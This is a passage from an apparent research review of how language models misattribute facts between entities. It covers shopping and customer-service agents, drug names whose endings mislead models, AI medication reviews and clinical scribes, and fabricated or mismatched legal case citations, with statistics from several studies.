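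The measured rate also depends on what the text is checked against. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) found that articles by a research agent built on GPT-4.1 had a conflict rate of 2.9% when compared with the sources the agent cited, and 24.7% when compared with Wikipedia.

### Matches by chance

Even researchers who look for a true subject can overcount, because a wrong guess may be true of someone else by coincidence. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birth year, and its wrong guesses fall evenly over a century. Each guess has a 1% chance of matching any particular namesake. If there are $k$ candidates and $m$ equally likely values, the chance of matching at least one candidate is

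$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

With five namesakes, the chance that a wrong birth year matches at least one of theirs by coincidence is about 5%. With 500 people, it is about 99%, so a researcher who compared wrong birth years with those of 500 people would find a "true subject" for nearly every one, even if the model had never confused one person with another.

A short list of candidates helps limit chance matches only if the property has many possible values. If ten professions are equally common, a wrong guess has a 41% chance of matching at least one of five namesakes. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a jacket is waterproof, the chance of matching at least one of five other jackets is 97% if both answers are equally common.

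A count therefore needs a baseline as well as a limited set of candidates. Suppose 20% of wrong birth years match one of five namesakes. If a share $q$ of the errors are real mix-ups, which always match, and the rest match only by chance, the observed share is $M = q + (1-q)P$, which gives

$$q = \frac{M - P}{1 - P} = \frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 16\%.$$

Birth years aren't spread evenly over a century, but researchers can measure how often a wrong year matches a namesake's by chance instead of assuming a rate. They could compare each wrong year with the birth years of people who share a name with someone else from the same period, people the model had no reason to confuse with the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar baseline for their small models, comparing the errors with random wrong answers, but studies of ordinary model output rarely have one.

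### Misattribution by agents

Zhu and colleagues give the most detailed count. They use the term "phantom merge" for three types of unsupported claim about the anchor, which is the entity an agent chooses. Suppose a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket. The agent opens the pages of two jackets and recommends one. That jacket's page gives a price of $90 but doesn't mention waterproofing, washing or a warranty.

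| Claim about the chosen jacket | What the agent had seen | Type |
|---|---|---|
| It is machine-washable. | Only the other jacket's page mentions machine washing | Cross-entity misattribution |
| It is waterproof. | Only the shopper's request mentions waterproofing | Constraint-to-anchor projection |
| It costs $80. | The jacket's own page gives $90, and no other source gives $80 | Anchor-slot fabrication |
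| It has a two-year warranty. | No source mentions a warranty | Pure hallucination |

The rates below exclude pure hallucinations, which are a separate class. A claim can be both a cross-entity misattribution and a projection, for instance if "waterproof" also appears on the other jacket's page. Anchor-slot fabrication applies only when neither of those labels fits. If the other jacket had cost $80, the wrong price would have been a cross-entity misattribution.

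Zhu and colleagues tested four open models in four domains: shopping, and customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. They used 2,000 attempts at shopping tasks and 1,000 attempts at tasks in each of the other domains. People annotated the shopping attempts. GPT-5.6 Astra annotated the others in two separate passes, and people audited 50 attempts for each combination of model and domain, with extra checks where the error rate was unusually high.

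The first two columns of figures in the table below show the share of runs with at least one phantom merge, first among all runs and then among runs where the agent completed the task correctly. The last three columns divide the erroneous claims by type.

| Domain | Model | All runs | Correct runs | Value from another entity | User's requirement | Contradicts the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
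| Retail | Mixtral 8x7B | 16.5% | 18.4% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Retail | Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Retail | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 89.3% |
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 3.1% | 1.3% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Airline | Mixtral 8x7B | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Airline | Gemma 4 31B | 4.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Airline | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |
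| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 18.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 30.6% | 43.1% |
| Telecom | Mixtral 8x7B | 11.7% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Telecom | Gemma 4 31B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Telecom | Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4% | 5.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Telecom | Qwen3-32B | 54.1% | 17.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | Mixtral 8x7B | 33.0% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 3.9% |
| Shopping | Gemma 4 31B | 41.7% | 45.5% | 2.6% | 95.9% | 1.5% |
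| Shopping | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.8% | 29.6% | 1.6% | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Shopping | Qwen3-32B | 46.8% | 55.6% | 29.5% | 63.3% | 7.2% |

Error rates range from 0.4% to 54.1%, but most of these errors aren't strict misattributions, in which the model gives one entity a value from another. In telecom, all of Qwen's and Llama's erroneous claims were strict misattributions. In shopping, strict misattributions made up less than a third of each model's erroneous claims, and most of the rest restated what the shopper had asked for.

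Qwen made errors in 46.8% of shopping runs, and 29.5% of its erroneous claims came from another product. Multiplying these percentages doesn't give the share of runs with a misattribution, because the first is a percentage of runs and the second is a percentage of claims. Suppose 50 of 100 runs contain errors, with 100 erroneous claims among them, 30 of which are misattributions. Multiplying gives 15%, but the 30 claims could be in 30 different runs or all in the same one, so the actual share could be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

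The share of runs with a misattribution can be determined exactly only when misattributions make up 0% or 100% of erroneous claims. For Qwen and Llama in telecom, every run with an error had a misattribution, so the rates are 54.1% and 27.4%. In five other combinations of model and domain, the rate is zero or close to it. For the rest, the share of runs with any error is an upper limit. Outside shopping, at most 3.1% of runs contained a misattribution in eight of the 12 combinations. The two telecom agents with high rates also did poorly at their main job. Qwen completed only 4.1% of telecom tasks correctly and Llama 3.6%.

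Chance could account for some of these matches. Zhu and colleagues count a claim as a cross-entity misattribution whenever the evidence for another entity supports it, and they don't estimate how many matches chance would produce. Customer records may well have fields with only a few possible values, and a wrong value in such a field will often match another record. But if chance explained most of the matches in telecom, some of Mixtral's errors there should also have matched other records, and none did.

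The shopping rates are also hard to generalize, because Zhu and colleagues selected those runs to emphasize situations with several entities, where the errors they were studying are more likely. They say the rates describe only this sample. If only one in ten ordinary shopping sessions were of this kind and the rest had no such errors, Qwen's rate would fall from 46.8% to less than 5%. The researchers sampled the other three domains from the benchmark's usual tasks, so those rates are representative of the benchmark, though not necessarily of real customers.

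Runs that completed the task correctly could still contain errors in the answer. In shopping, between 29.6% and 55.6% of correct runs contained one, and for all four models the rate was higher among correct runs than among all runs. Most of these errors were requirements restated as properties of the product. The right product probably meets the requirements, so many of these claims may be true even though the agent had no evidence for them. Qwen's telecom runs are a clearer case because all the errors there came from other entities. Only about 41 of the 1,000 runs were correct, and about seven of those contained a misattribution that a test of task completion alone would have missed.

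### Entity errors in other recent studies

Researchers have also annotated errors in settings other than agents that work from records. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, asked AI assistants about meeting transcripts. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had people mark ten types of error in summaries of conversations. Liu, Li and Tan (2026), in *LongSearchEval*, used AI judges to look for faults in web searches by 16 models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes references that a program could not verify and sorts them by how closely they resemble real publications.

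| Study | What the researchers classified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khairy and colleagues | About 1,050 faulty answers by GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | Speaker misattribution, overconfident paraphrase and unjustified quantification together made up over 60% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B | Most types of hallucination appeared in about 15% to 30% of summaries |
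| Liu, Li and Tan | 6,503 search steps that the judges flagged | "Wrong entity" is one of seven types that together make up 21% |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | 2,419 false passages in Arabic answers | 59% gave a wrong fact, such as the wrong person or date, and 11% were fabrications |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | References that the program could not verify | 58% were probably real, 31% were near misses, 5% only loosely resembled a real work, and 6% resembled none |

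Of the categories in these studies, speaker misattribution in meetings comes closest to a misattribution error. The candidates are the people at the meeting, and a specific remark is unlikely to match by chance what another speaker said. But the figure of over 60% also covers two other kinds of error, and it is a share of failures that Khairy and colleagues deliberately searched for. Their program learned which kinds of question produced faults and asked more of them. In one comparison, it found faults in 7.1% of answers, against 2.9% when it chose questions at random. The mix of errors could easily be different for the questions people usually ask.

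The summaries that Ramnath and colleagues studied involved only two speakers, a human and an AI assistant, so a remark credited to the wrong one would normally belong to the other. They also have a category called "wrong linking", for summaries that pair up the wrong details. In their example, a recipe for "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes one for roasted potato and beet salad, much like a conjunction error in human memory. Their figures count summaries, so a summary with five errors of one type counts the same as a summary with one.

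The name of an error category doesn't always show whether it contains misattribution errors. Liu, Li and Tan's examples of "wrong entity" include a heating controller that a model listed among smart thermostats, which is a mistake about the kind of product rather than a misattribution. In another case, a web page listed one version of a graphics processor at $3.09 an hour and the 80-gigabyte version at $3.18, and the model gave $3.09 as the price of the 80-gigabyte version. This misattribution error is in the category for claims that the source doesn't support.

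Bekhouche and colleagues report a similar case, in which a model was asked which prophet in the Quran built ships and answered Moses instead of Noah. It also cited the wrong verses, and the researchers use the answer as an example of wrong source attribution rather than an entity error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that many of 245 false answers in a Japanese test replaced one entity with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another, but doesn't give a number.

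The study of references concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent them. That may be right, but its count could include chance matches, because a larger database of publications is more likely to contain something that resembles a given plausible title. Similarity also can't show whether a reference is a garbled version of one real paper or combines one paper's title with another's author list.

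*Demystifying Funding* (2026) includes a small error analysis showing that it is feasible to trace wrong values to their source. A model extracted details from descriptions of UK research funding, and in 47 cases it filled in a field that should have been empty. In 17 of these, the value was correct for a different field, such as a grant's maximum duration given as its minimum. The other 30 were hallucinations. The 17 values came from the right funding program, so they aren't misattribution errors, but researchers could trace values to other programs in the same way.

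Counts by AI judges need particular caution. The judges that Liu, Li and Tan used looked for content related to wrong answers, even where the search step was sound. In one sample, the judges flagged 349 steps, but a separate audit for steps where the agent had explicitly committed to an error found none. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 235 of 606 flags were the checker's mistakes. Experts confirmed 59 distinct errors in that study, and 42% of them were wrong numerical thresholds. Some of these thresholds may belong to another drug or condition, but the classification doesn't record that.

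Error rates measured on older models may also be far higher than those of current models. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests conversations about stroke care, found hallucinations in nine responses from OpenAI's o3 in October 2025 and in none from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Models still make many errors on harder tasks. In the web searches that Liu, Li and Tan studied, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, cited adequate support for only 68% of the items in its answers. Neither study reports misattribution separately, so it isn't clear whether it has declined as fast as other errors.

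## Medicine: properties of the wrong drug and records of the wrong patient

The World Health Organization (WHO) standardizes many generic drug name endings to signal a drug's class. A drug whose name ends in "-cillin" is an antibiotic related to penicillin, and one whose name ends in "-olol" is a beta blocker. These endings help doctors and pharmacists, but they also let a language model infer a good deal about a drug it has read almost nothing about. The inference is usually right for properties the whole class shares, but it fails for properties that differ within the class, such as how a beta blocker leaves the body.

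### What a model infers from a drug's name

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on this shortcut. They took standard name parts, or affixes, from an American Medical Association list and built matching sets of three names: a real drug, such as ampicillin; a fictitious drug with a made-up stem and the real ending, such as "dimicillin"; and a nonsense name, such as "dimiglimto". They searched Google to make sure none of the fictitious names belonged to a real medicine.

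Ten models answered two kinds of question about these names. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several small models, some with medical training. The multiple-choice question was "What is dimicillin?", with four options: the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open question was whether dimicillin is effective and appropriate for treating some condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the answer to the open question treated the drug as real.

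The models accepted fictitious drugs more readily than nonsense words. Larger models were more likely than small ones to choose the definition that fits the drug name's ending. On the open questions, two small medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often accepted real, fictitious and nonsense names alike. Some models described "tablecillin" as a medicine. Telling models to reason before they answered made them less likely to accept fictitious drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

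To find out how much the ending matters when a drug is real, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. Let $p_{RR}$ be the probability that a model gives the expected answer for the real name, where the first letter stands for the stem and the second for the ending. For $p_{NR}$ only the ending is real, for $p_{RN}$ only the stem is real, and for $p_{NN}$ both parts are nonsense. The three scores are

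$$\text{Affix} = \frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}, \qquad \text{Stem} = \frac{p_{RN}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}},$$

$$\text{Holistic} = \frac{p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}.$$

Suppose a model picks the right definition with probability 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.7 for "dimicillin", 0.2 for "ampiglimto" and 0.1 for "dimiglimto". The real name raises the probability by 0.8 compared with the nonsense name "dimiglimto". The ending alone raises it by 0.6, so the affix score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The stem alone raises it by 0.1, so the stem score is 0.125. The remaining 0.1 appears only when the right stem and ending occur together, so the holistic score is also 0.125. The three scores always add up to 1, and the high affix score here means the model recognizes ampicillin mainly by its ending.

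The researchers averaged each score over ten sets of nonsense parts. They classified a drug by its highest score if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest, and otherwise called it mixed. They set aside drugs for which the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1. The table shows the results for 653 drugs and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

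| Model | Question | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | Mainly the stem, or mixed | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 34 | 384 |
| OLMo 3 | Open | 80 | 172 | 67 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 40 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 | Open | 110 | 187 | 98 | 258 |
| Meditron3 | Multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 55 | 242 |
| Meditron3 | Open | 39 | 97 | 43 | 474 |

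The models relied on the ending more when naming a drug's class than when judging whether the drug suited a condition. Meditron3 has 474 drugs in the last column because it accepted almost any string as a drug, so a real name made little difference. In OLMo 3, holistic scores tended to be higher for drugs that appeared more often in the training text, although the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.19). The model is therefore most likely to treat rarely mentioned drugs as little more than members of their class.

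Relying on a drug's ending often works. OLMo 3 chose the right definition for 74% of the drugs it recognized by their endings and for 76% of those it recognized by the whole name. The risk is in questions about properties that vary within a class, which neither task included. A model could pass both tests on metoprolol and still attribute atenolol's route of elimination to it.

The models' explanations seldom reveal the shortcut. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their choices for 70 real drugs that they recognized mainly by the ending of the name. Each model mentioned the ending at most three times.

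### Where the ending takes effect

The researchers also used activation patching to look for the shortcut inside OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. They gave a model a question about a nonsense name, then replaced one of its hidden states with the hidden state from the same position in a question about a name with a real ending. If this made the expected answer more likely, that hidden state carried information about the ending.

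They did this for 168 matched sets of names and found strong effects at the end of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the end of the whole question, in later layers. The models thus seem to compute the class soon after processing the name and pass it to the position where they produce the answer. Copying over a real stem had much less effect. For drugs that a model recognized by their endings, restoring the ending alone had nearly as much effect as restoring the whole name.

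In OLMo 3, a single direction in layer 8 of 32 was enough to control the shortcut. Pushing the hidden state one way along it made the model switch to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the fictitious names it had firmly accepted, and pushing the other way made it accept 76% of the names it had firmly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. These experiments show how a model assigns a name to a class, but not how it then selects the particular drug in that class whose facts it attaches to the name.

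### Facts borrowed from real drugs

Two annotators checked 70 answers in which models had accepted a fictitious drug as real. They could trace at least some claims to real drugs in 78.56% of the answers. Every claim was traceable in 31.42%, and 47.14% mixed traceable claims with invented ones. Models often treated the fictitious name as another name for a real drug and gave it that drug's properties.

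This shows that models fill gaps with facts about real drugs. But a fact attached to a nonexistent drug counts as a fabrication, so the 78.56% is not a misattribution rate. The sample also included only answers that had already accepted a fictitious drug as real. Some matches may mean little, since a claim such as "treats bacterial infections" is true of many antibiotics.

Mo and colleagues give two examples of OLMo 3 confusing real drugs. In one, the model was asked whether antazoline helps with allergic conjunctivitis. It answered that antazoline works by constricting blood vessels and doesn't treat the underlying allergy, and it recommended antihistamines instead. But antazoline is an antihistamine, and the mechanism the model described belongs to naphazoline, a real drug with a similar name. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that made-up names with the same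 ending received a higher probability than the real one.

The other example is seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43. OLMo 3 attributed to it the targets, trials and evidence of effectiveness of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". The researchers found no borrowed facts in the model's answers about minocycline and zolpidem, which had high holistic scores. Four chosen cases from one small model can't show how often real drugs get mixed up, or how well the scores predict these errors.

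### Medication reviews in the NHS

Real patient records give a better idea of how much such errors matter compared with other errors. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand, Borsi and colleagues gave the records of 277 British National Health Service patients to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to identify problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do about them, and a clinician checked its work.

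The model's review was entirely correct for 46.9% of the patients. The researchers found 178 failures, five of which concerned what a medicine contains or what kind of drug it is. Three of the five involved Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate. In one review, the model indicated that Monomil XL contained clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. It called Monomil XL a calcium channel blocker in another review and an opioid in a third. In the first two reviews, it then warned that the patient was taking two drugs of the same kind.

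The model made a different mistake each time, so the errors probably came from a lack of reliable information about the brand rather than a fixed confusion with one other drug. The brand name also has no standardized ending that could have indicated the drug's class. Normand and colleagues don't trace where the wrong properties came from, so it isn't clear that all three cases meet the definition of misattribution.

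The painkiller Zapain contains codeine and paracetamol, but the model listed its ingredients as tramadol and acetaminophen. Acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol, so the model's only error was replacing codeine with another opioid.

Factual errors of all kinds accounted for 25 of the 178 failures, or 14%. Eleven of these were wrong thresholds from clinical guidelines. In others, the model treated creams and similar products as if the body absorbed them like tablets, which gives one form of a drug the properties of another. The remaining 153 failures were errors of judgment. In one, the model recommended stopping one of a patient's two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, although the patient needed both strengths to reach the intended dose of 3.75 mg.

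Errors about a drug's composition or class thus made up less than 3% of the failures. The true share may differ, because the clinician saw the model's review before judging the case and may have missed some of its mistakes. These errors are among the easiest to prevent. The model worked without reference books, and Normand and colleagues suggest having the system look up each drug's composition in an authoritative source.

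### Wrong speaker, wrong person and wrong drug in clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. The patient, the clinician and a relative may all speak, and they may discuss the illnesses and medicines of several people, so the scribe has many chances to attach a true statement to the wrong person.

The mistake can happen before a language model writes anything. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that software can transcribe the words correctly but assign them to the wrong speaker. A clinician's question may then become something the patient reported, or a relative's illness may become the patient's own. A wrong name in the final note therefore doesn't by itself show that the language model attached a fact to the wrong person.

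Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, all recorded with actors, simulated or written for research. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute the 5,898 most important suspected errors, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 findings in another sample.

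The search for facts assigned to the wrong person or source produced 28 of the 618 findings. One note assigned the breast cancer of the patient's maternal grandmother to the patient's mother. The note's history section contradicted this, so the scribe may well have captured the right relative and then attached the cancer to the wrong one. The binding view would explain that better than a transcription mistake would.

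The notes also contained swapped drugs. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list gave nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another note, Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. The names are similar enough that a scribe could mishear one as the other. Such errors persist even when a scribe also has video. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, one such scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 details wrongly, including eight drug names. For example, it recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin.

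Two other studies come from clinics that used scribes with real patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 of their own notes. One category, "accidental inclusion", covers real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or misattributed. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In another, it confused a drug the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before.

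Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analyzed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, left about individual notes. An algorithm grouped the 390 safety-related comments by topic. One group, which the researchers labeled "misattribution and misidentification", included comments about confusion between the histories of patients and their caregivers.

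| Study | What the figures count | Closest to misattribution | Invention | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 618 confirmed findings | 28 (4.5%) | 97 (15.7%) | 78 (12.6%) |
| Taylor | 356 notes | 33 (9.3%) | 41 (11.5%) | 64 (18.0%) |
| Dai and colleagues | 390 comments | 37 (9.5%) | No separate group | No separate group |

In the two studies that separate the types, misattribution is less common than invention or omission. But none of the percentages measures misattribution alone, because the UC Davis category includes irrelevant details and the San Francisco group includes wrong past diagnoses. Comments are also a poor guide to frequency. Physicians commented on fewer than 1% of the 50,123 visits in San Francisco, and one physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments collected before the researchers removed those unrelated to safety.

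The figures from Fox and colleagues depend heavily on how strictly the reviewing models judged. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample again with more lenient instructions, it confirmed 79% of all suspected errors instead of 9%. Under the original instructions, the models confirmed 21% of suspected wrong-person errors but only 6% of suspected omissions, so wrong-person errors made up 2.3% of the suspected errors but 4.5% of the confirmed ones. Whose illness it was can be checked in the transcript, whereas what a note should include is a matter of opinion.

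Counting findings can also make a problem in one note look common, because several searches could report the same error. The researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. When they grouped the findings by content, 18 were about illnesses assigned to the wrong relative, and all 18 came from a single note.

A model can also put one person's medical facts in another person's record. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. In one incident, a nurse came into the room during a visit to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the AI scribe included the discussion in the note for the patient being seen. In another, a scribe gave a patient the transplant status of their spouse. The interviews show that such errors happen in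 ordinary care, but not how often. A program that summarizes existing charts could mix up patients in other ways, for instance by drawing on a misfiled document, but these studies of scribes didn't test that.

### Why clinicians may miss a borrowed fact

A misattributed fact can feel familiar to the clinician who checks the note. If a patient's husband mentioned his anxiety medication during the visit and the note lists it as hers, the doctor will remember hearing about the drug, but to catch the error must also remember whose it was, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

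Attributing one drug's properties to another in the same class poses a similar problem. A doctor may find the false claim that the kidneys clear metoprolol plausible, because they do clear atenolol. The writing doesn't reveal the error either. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a note may read naturally even when attributing a statement to the wrong speaker has changed the note's clinical meaning.

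These are reasons to expect clinicians to miss such errors, not measurements of how often they do. Fox and colleagues did not test which errors a clinician would catch before signing. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, but some of those notes may have needed no changes. Clinicians could report only errors that somebody had noticed, so the interviews, comments and ratings leave out any that everyone missed.

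Evidence about harm is mostly hypothetical. The UC Davis physicians rated how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to accidental inclusions in five notes, to hallucinations in nine and to omissions in seven. They gave the error about the spouse's anxiety medication a 2. In the NHS study, a clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm and 43.5% would cause mild harm if someone followed the model's advice without further review. Only one failure was potentially severe, and it was not a misattribution error. The model had recommended stopping verapamil without accounting for why the patient took it.

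Those judgments cover failures of all kinds, and none of these studies followed what happened to patients. Normand and colleagues describe a trial that did look for harm. Clinicians at 15 clinics in Nairobi used a GPT-4o system to check their decisions, and across 39,849 visits the trial's researchers detected no case in which its advice hurt a patient. But they grouped errors by stage of care, such as diagnosis and treatment, so the trial can't show what happens when a clinician acts on a fact about the wrong drug or the wrong person.

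## Law: real cases under the wrong name or with the wrong holding

Legal briefs normally give a source for each fact, which clinical notes rarely do. A US case citation also identifies its source in several independent ways, so when a citation mixes parts of different cases, a reader with access to the right databases can trace each part to its original case.

### The parts of a case citation

A typical citation is "*Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.*, 556 F.3d 177, 201 (4th Cir. 2009)".

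| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.* | The parties to the case |
| Reporter citation | 556 F.3d 177 | The decision starts on page 177 of volume 556 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series |
| Pincite | 201 | The exact page that supports the point |
| Court and year | 4th Cir. 2009 | The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided the case in 2009 |

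A reporter is a series of volumes of court decisions. Lawyers cite decisions not printed in a reporter by the court's case number and often a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription databases. The proposition is the statement a lawyer cites a case to support. It is often the case's holding, the legal conclusion on which the court based its decision.

A citation can combine real parts incorrectly. It may pair one case's name with another's number, or point to a page where the court discusses something else. Even when all the parts match, the brief may credit the court with something it never said.

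### A citation made from parts of several cases

In a lawsuit over a cleaning product, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a Pennsylvania decision of March 27, 2019, with a case number and the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. In the opinion in that lawsuit, *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Judge Baylson (2025) traced the name to a 1997 decision of the Supreme Court of North Carolina, the Westlaw number to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York, and the case number to a criminal appeal. A second citation in the same briefs had similar faults, and the judge wrote that both appeared to be AI hallucinations made from parts of actual cases. The lawyer never said whether AI was involved, and blamed the Tinch citation on proofreading while tired.

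The citation attaches *Dolberry*'s Westlaw number to *Tinch*, but this may be a coincidence rather than a confusion of the two cases. Nothing obvious links them, and if most Westlaw numbers are in use, an invented number will usually belong to some real document. The dates fit this explanation. The New York court decided *Dolberry* one day after the date in the false citation, and the Westlaw number in the second false citation belongs to a decision from nine days before the date given there. A model that had learned roughly which numbers go with which dates could produce both numbers without having learned anything about the decisions they belong to.

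Sometimes a citation gives a real volume and page number under an invented case name. In a Michigan immigration case, government counsel cited "Taylor v. Hott" with the volume and page of *Atkins v. CGI Technologies & Solutions*, a case about commercial arbitration. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the judge could find no case called Taylor v. Hott from the court that had supposedly decided it. The citation is a fabrication because the named case doesn't exist.

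### How often ChatGPT gets citations wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the Tinch citation as an example of a mismatched case name. The researchers measured how often eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, got citations wrong. Each was the default free model in its time. They took court filings that contained AI errors, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave every model the same 92 prompts. They then checked more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

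About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

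These rates combine citations that match no real case with citations whose name and number belong to different cases. Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures, so the trend can't show whether mismatches have become more common. The rates also leave out real cases cited for the wrong proposition, so they are a lower limit on the share of faulty citations.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscure cases are harder to verify, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all and the early GPT-4o models made the fewest errors. The comparison doesn't cover models released after late 2025.

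### An automatic citation checker

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test whether AI can catch such errors. It consists of 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are summaries of holdings that language models wrote for an earlier study. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

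The researchers sorted the errors into five types. The last two columns of the table show the share of each type that two AI agents found in the 390 texts set aside for testing.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Number in benchmark | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The citation matches no real case | 158 | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | The name and number belong to different real cases | 189 | 100% | 100% |
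| Incorrect pincite | The page does not support the point | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the proposition | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |

An agent first lists every citation, quotation and holding in the text. It then looks up the cases in CourtListener, reads the opinions and searches the web, and after each step it records whether each item is correct, false or unresolved. It must stop after 30 steps, a limit GPT-5 reached on 29.5% of the texts, partly because it often repeated searches that had already failed.

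Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors as an agent, compared with 58.2% without tools. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, so its F1 score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.408 \times 0.844}{0.408 + 0.844} \approx 55\%.$$

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, when it ran on the model Opus 4.8. It found 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged did contain errors. A court clerk who wants to miss nothing might still prefer GPT-5, but would have to look up many correct citations.

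Some of the false alarms come from closed databases. The test texts contain 132 correct citations that don't turn up in CourtListener, most likely because they use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. GPT-5 labeled 25% of these false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 65.9% false. Closed databases also explain much of the trouble with pincites, since for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

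Claude Code wrongly flagged only about 11% of the 132 citations. It searched for the text of the decision instead of relying on the Westlaw number. Liu and colleagues point out that a text search confirms what the case says but not that the number belongs to it, so a real case cited with another case's number could pass the check.

The perfect scores on mismatched names don't show how an agent would handle the Tinch citation either. The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could find, and took the substitute names and numbers from a public collection of cases. A free database could therefore expose most of the planted mismatches, whereas the Tinch citation used a Westlaw number.

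### Borrowed, invented and distorted holdings

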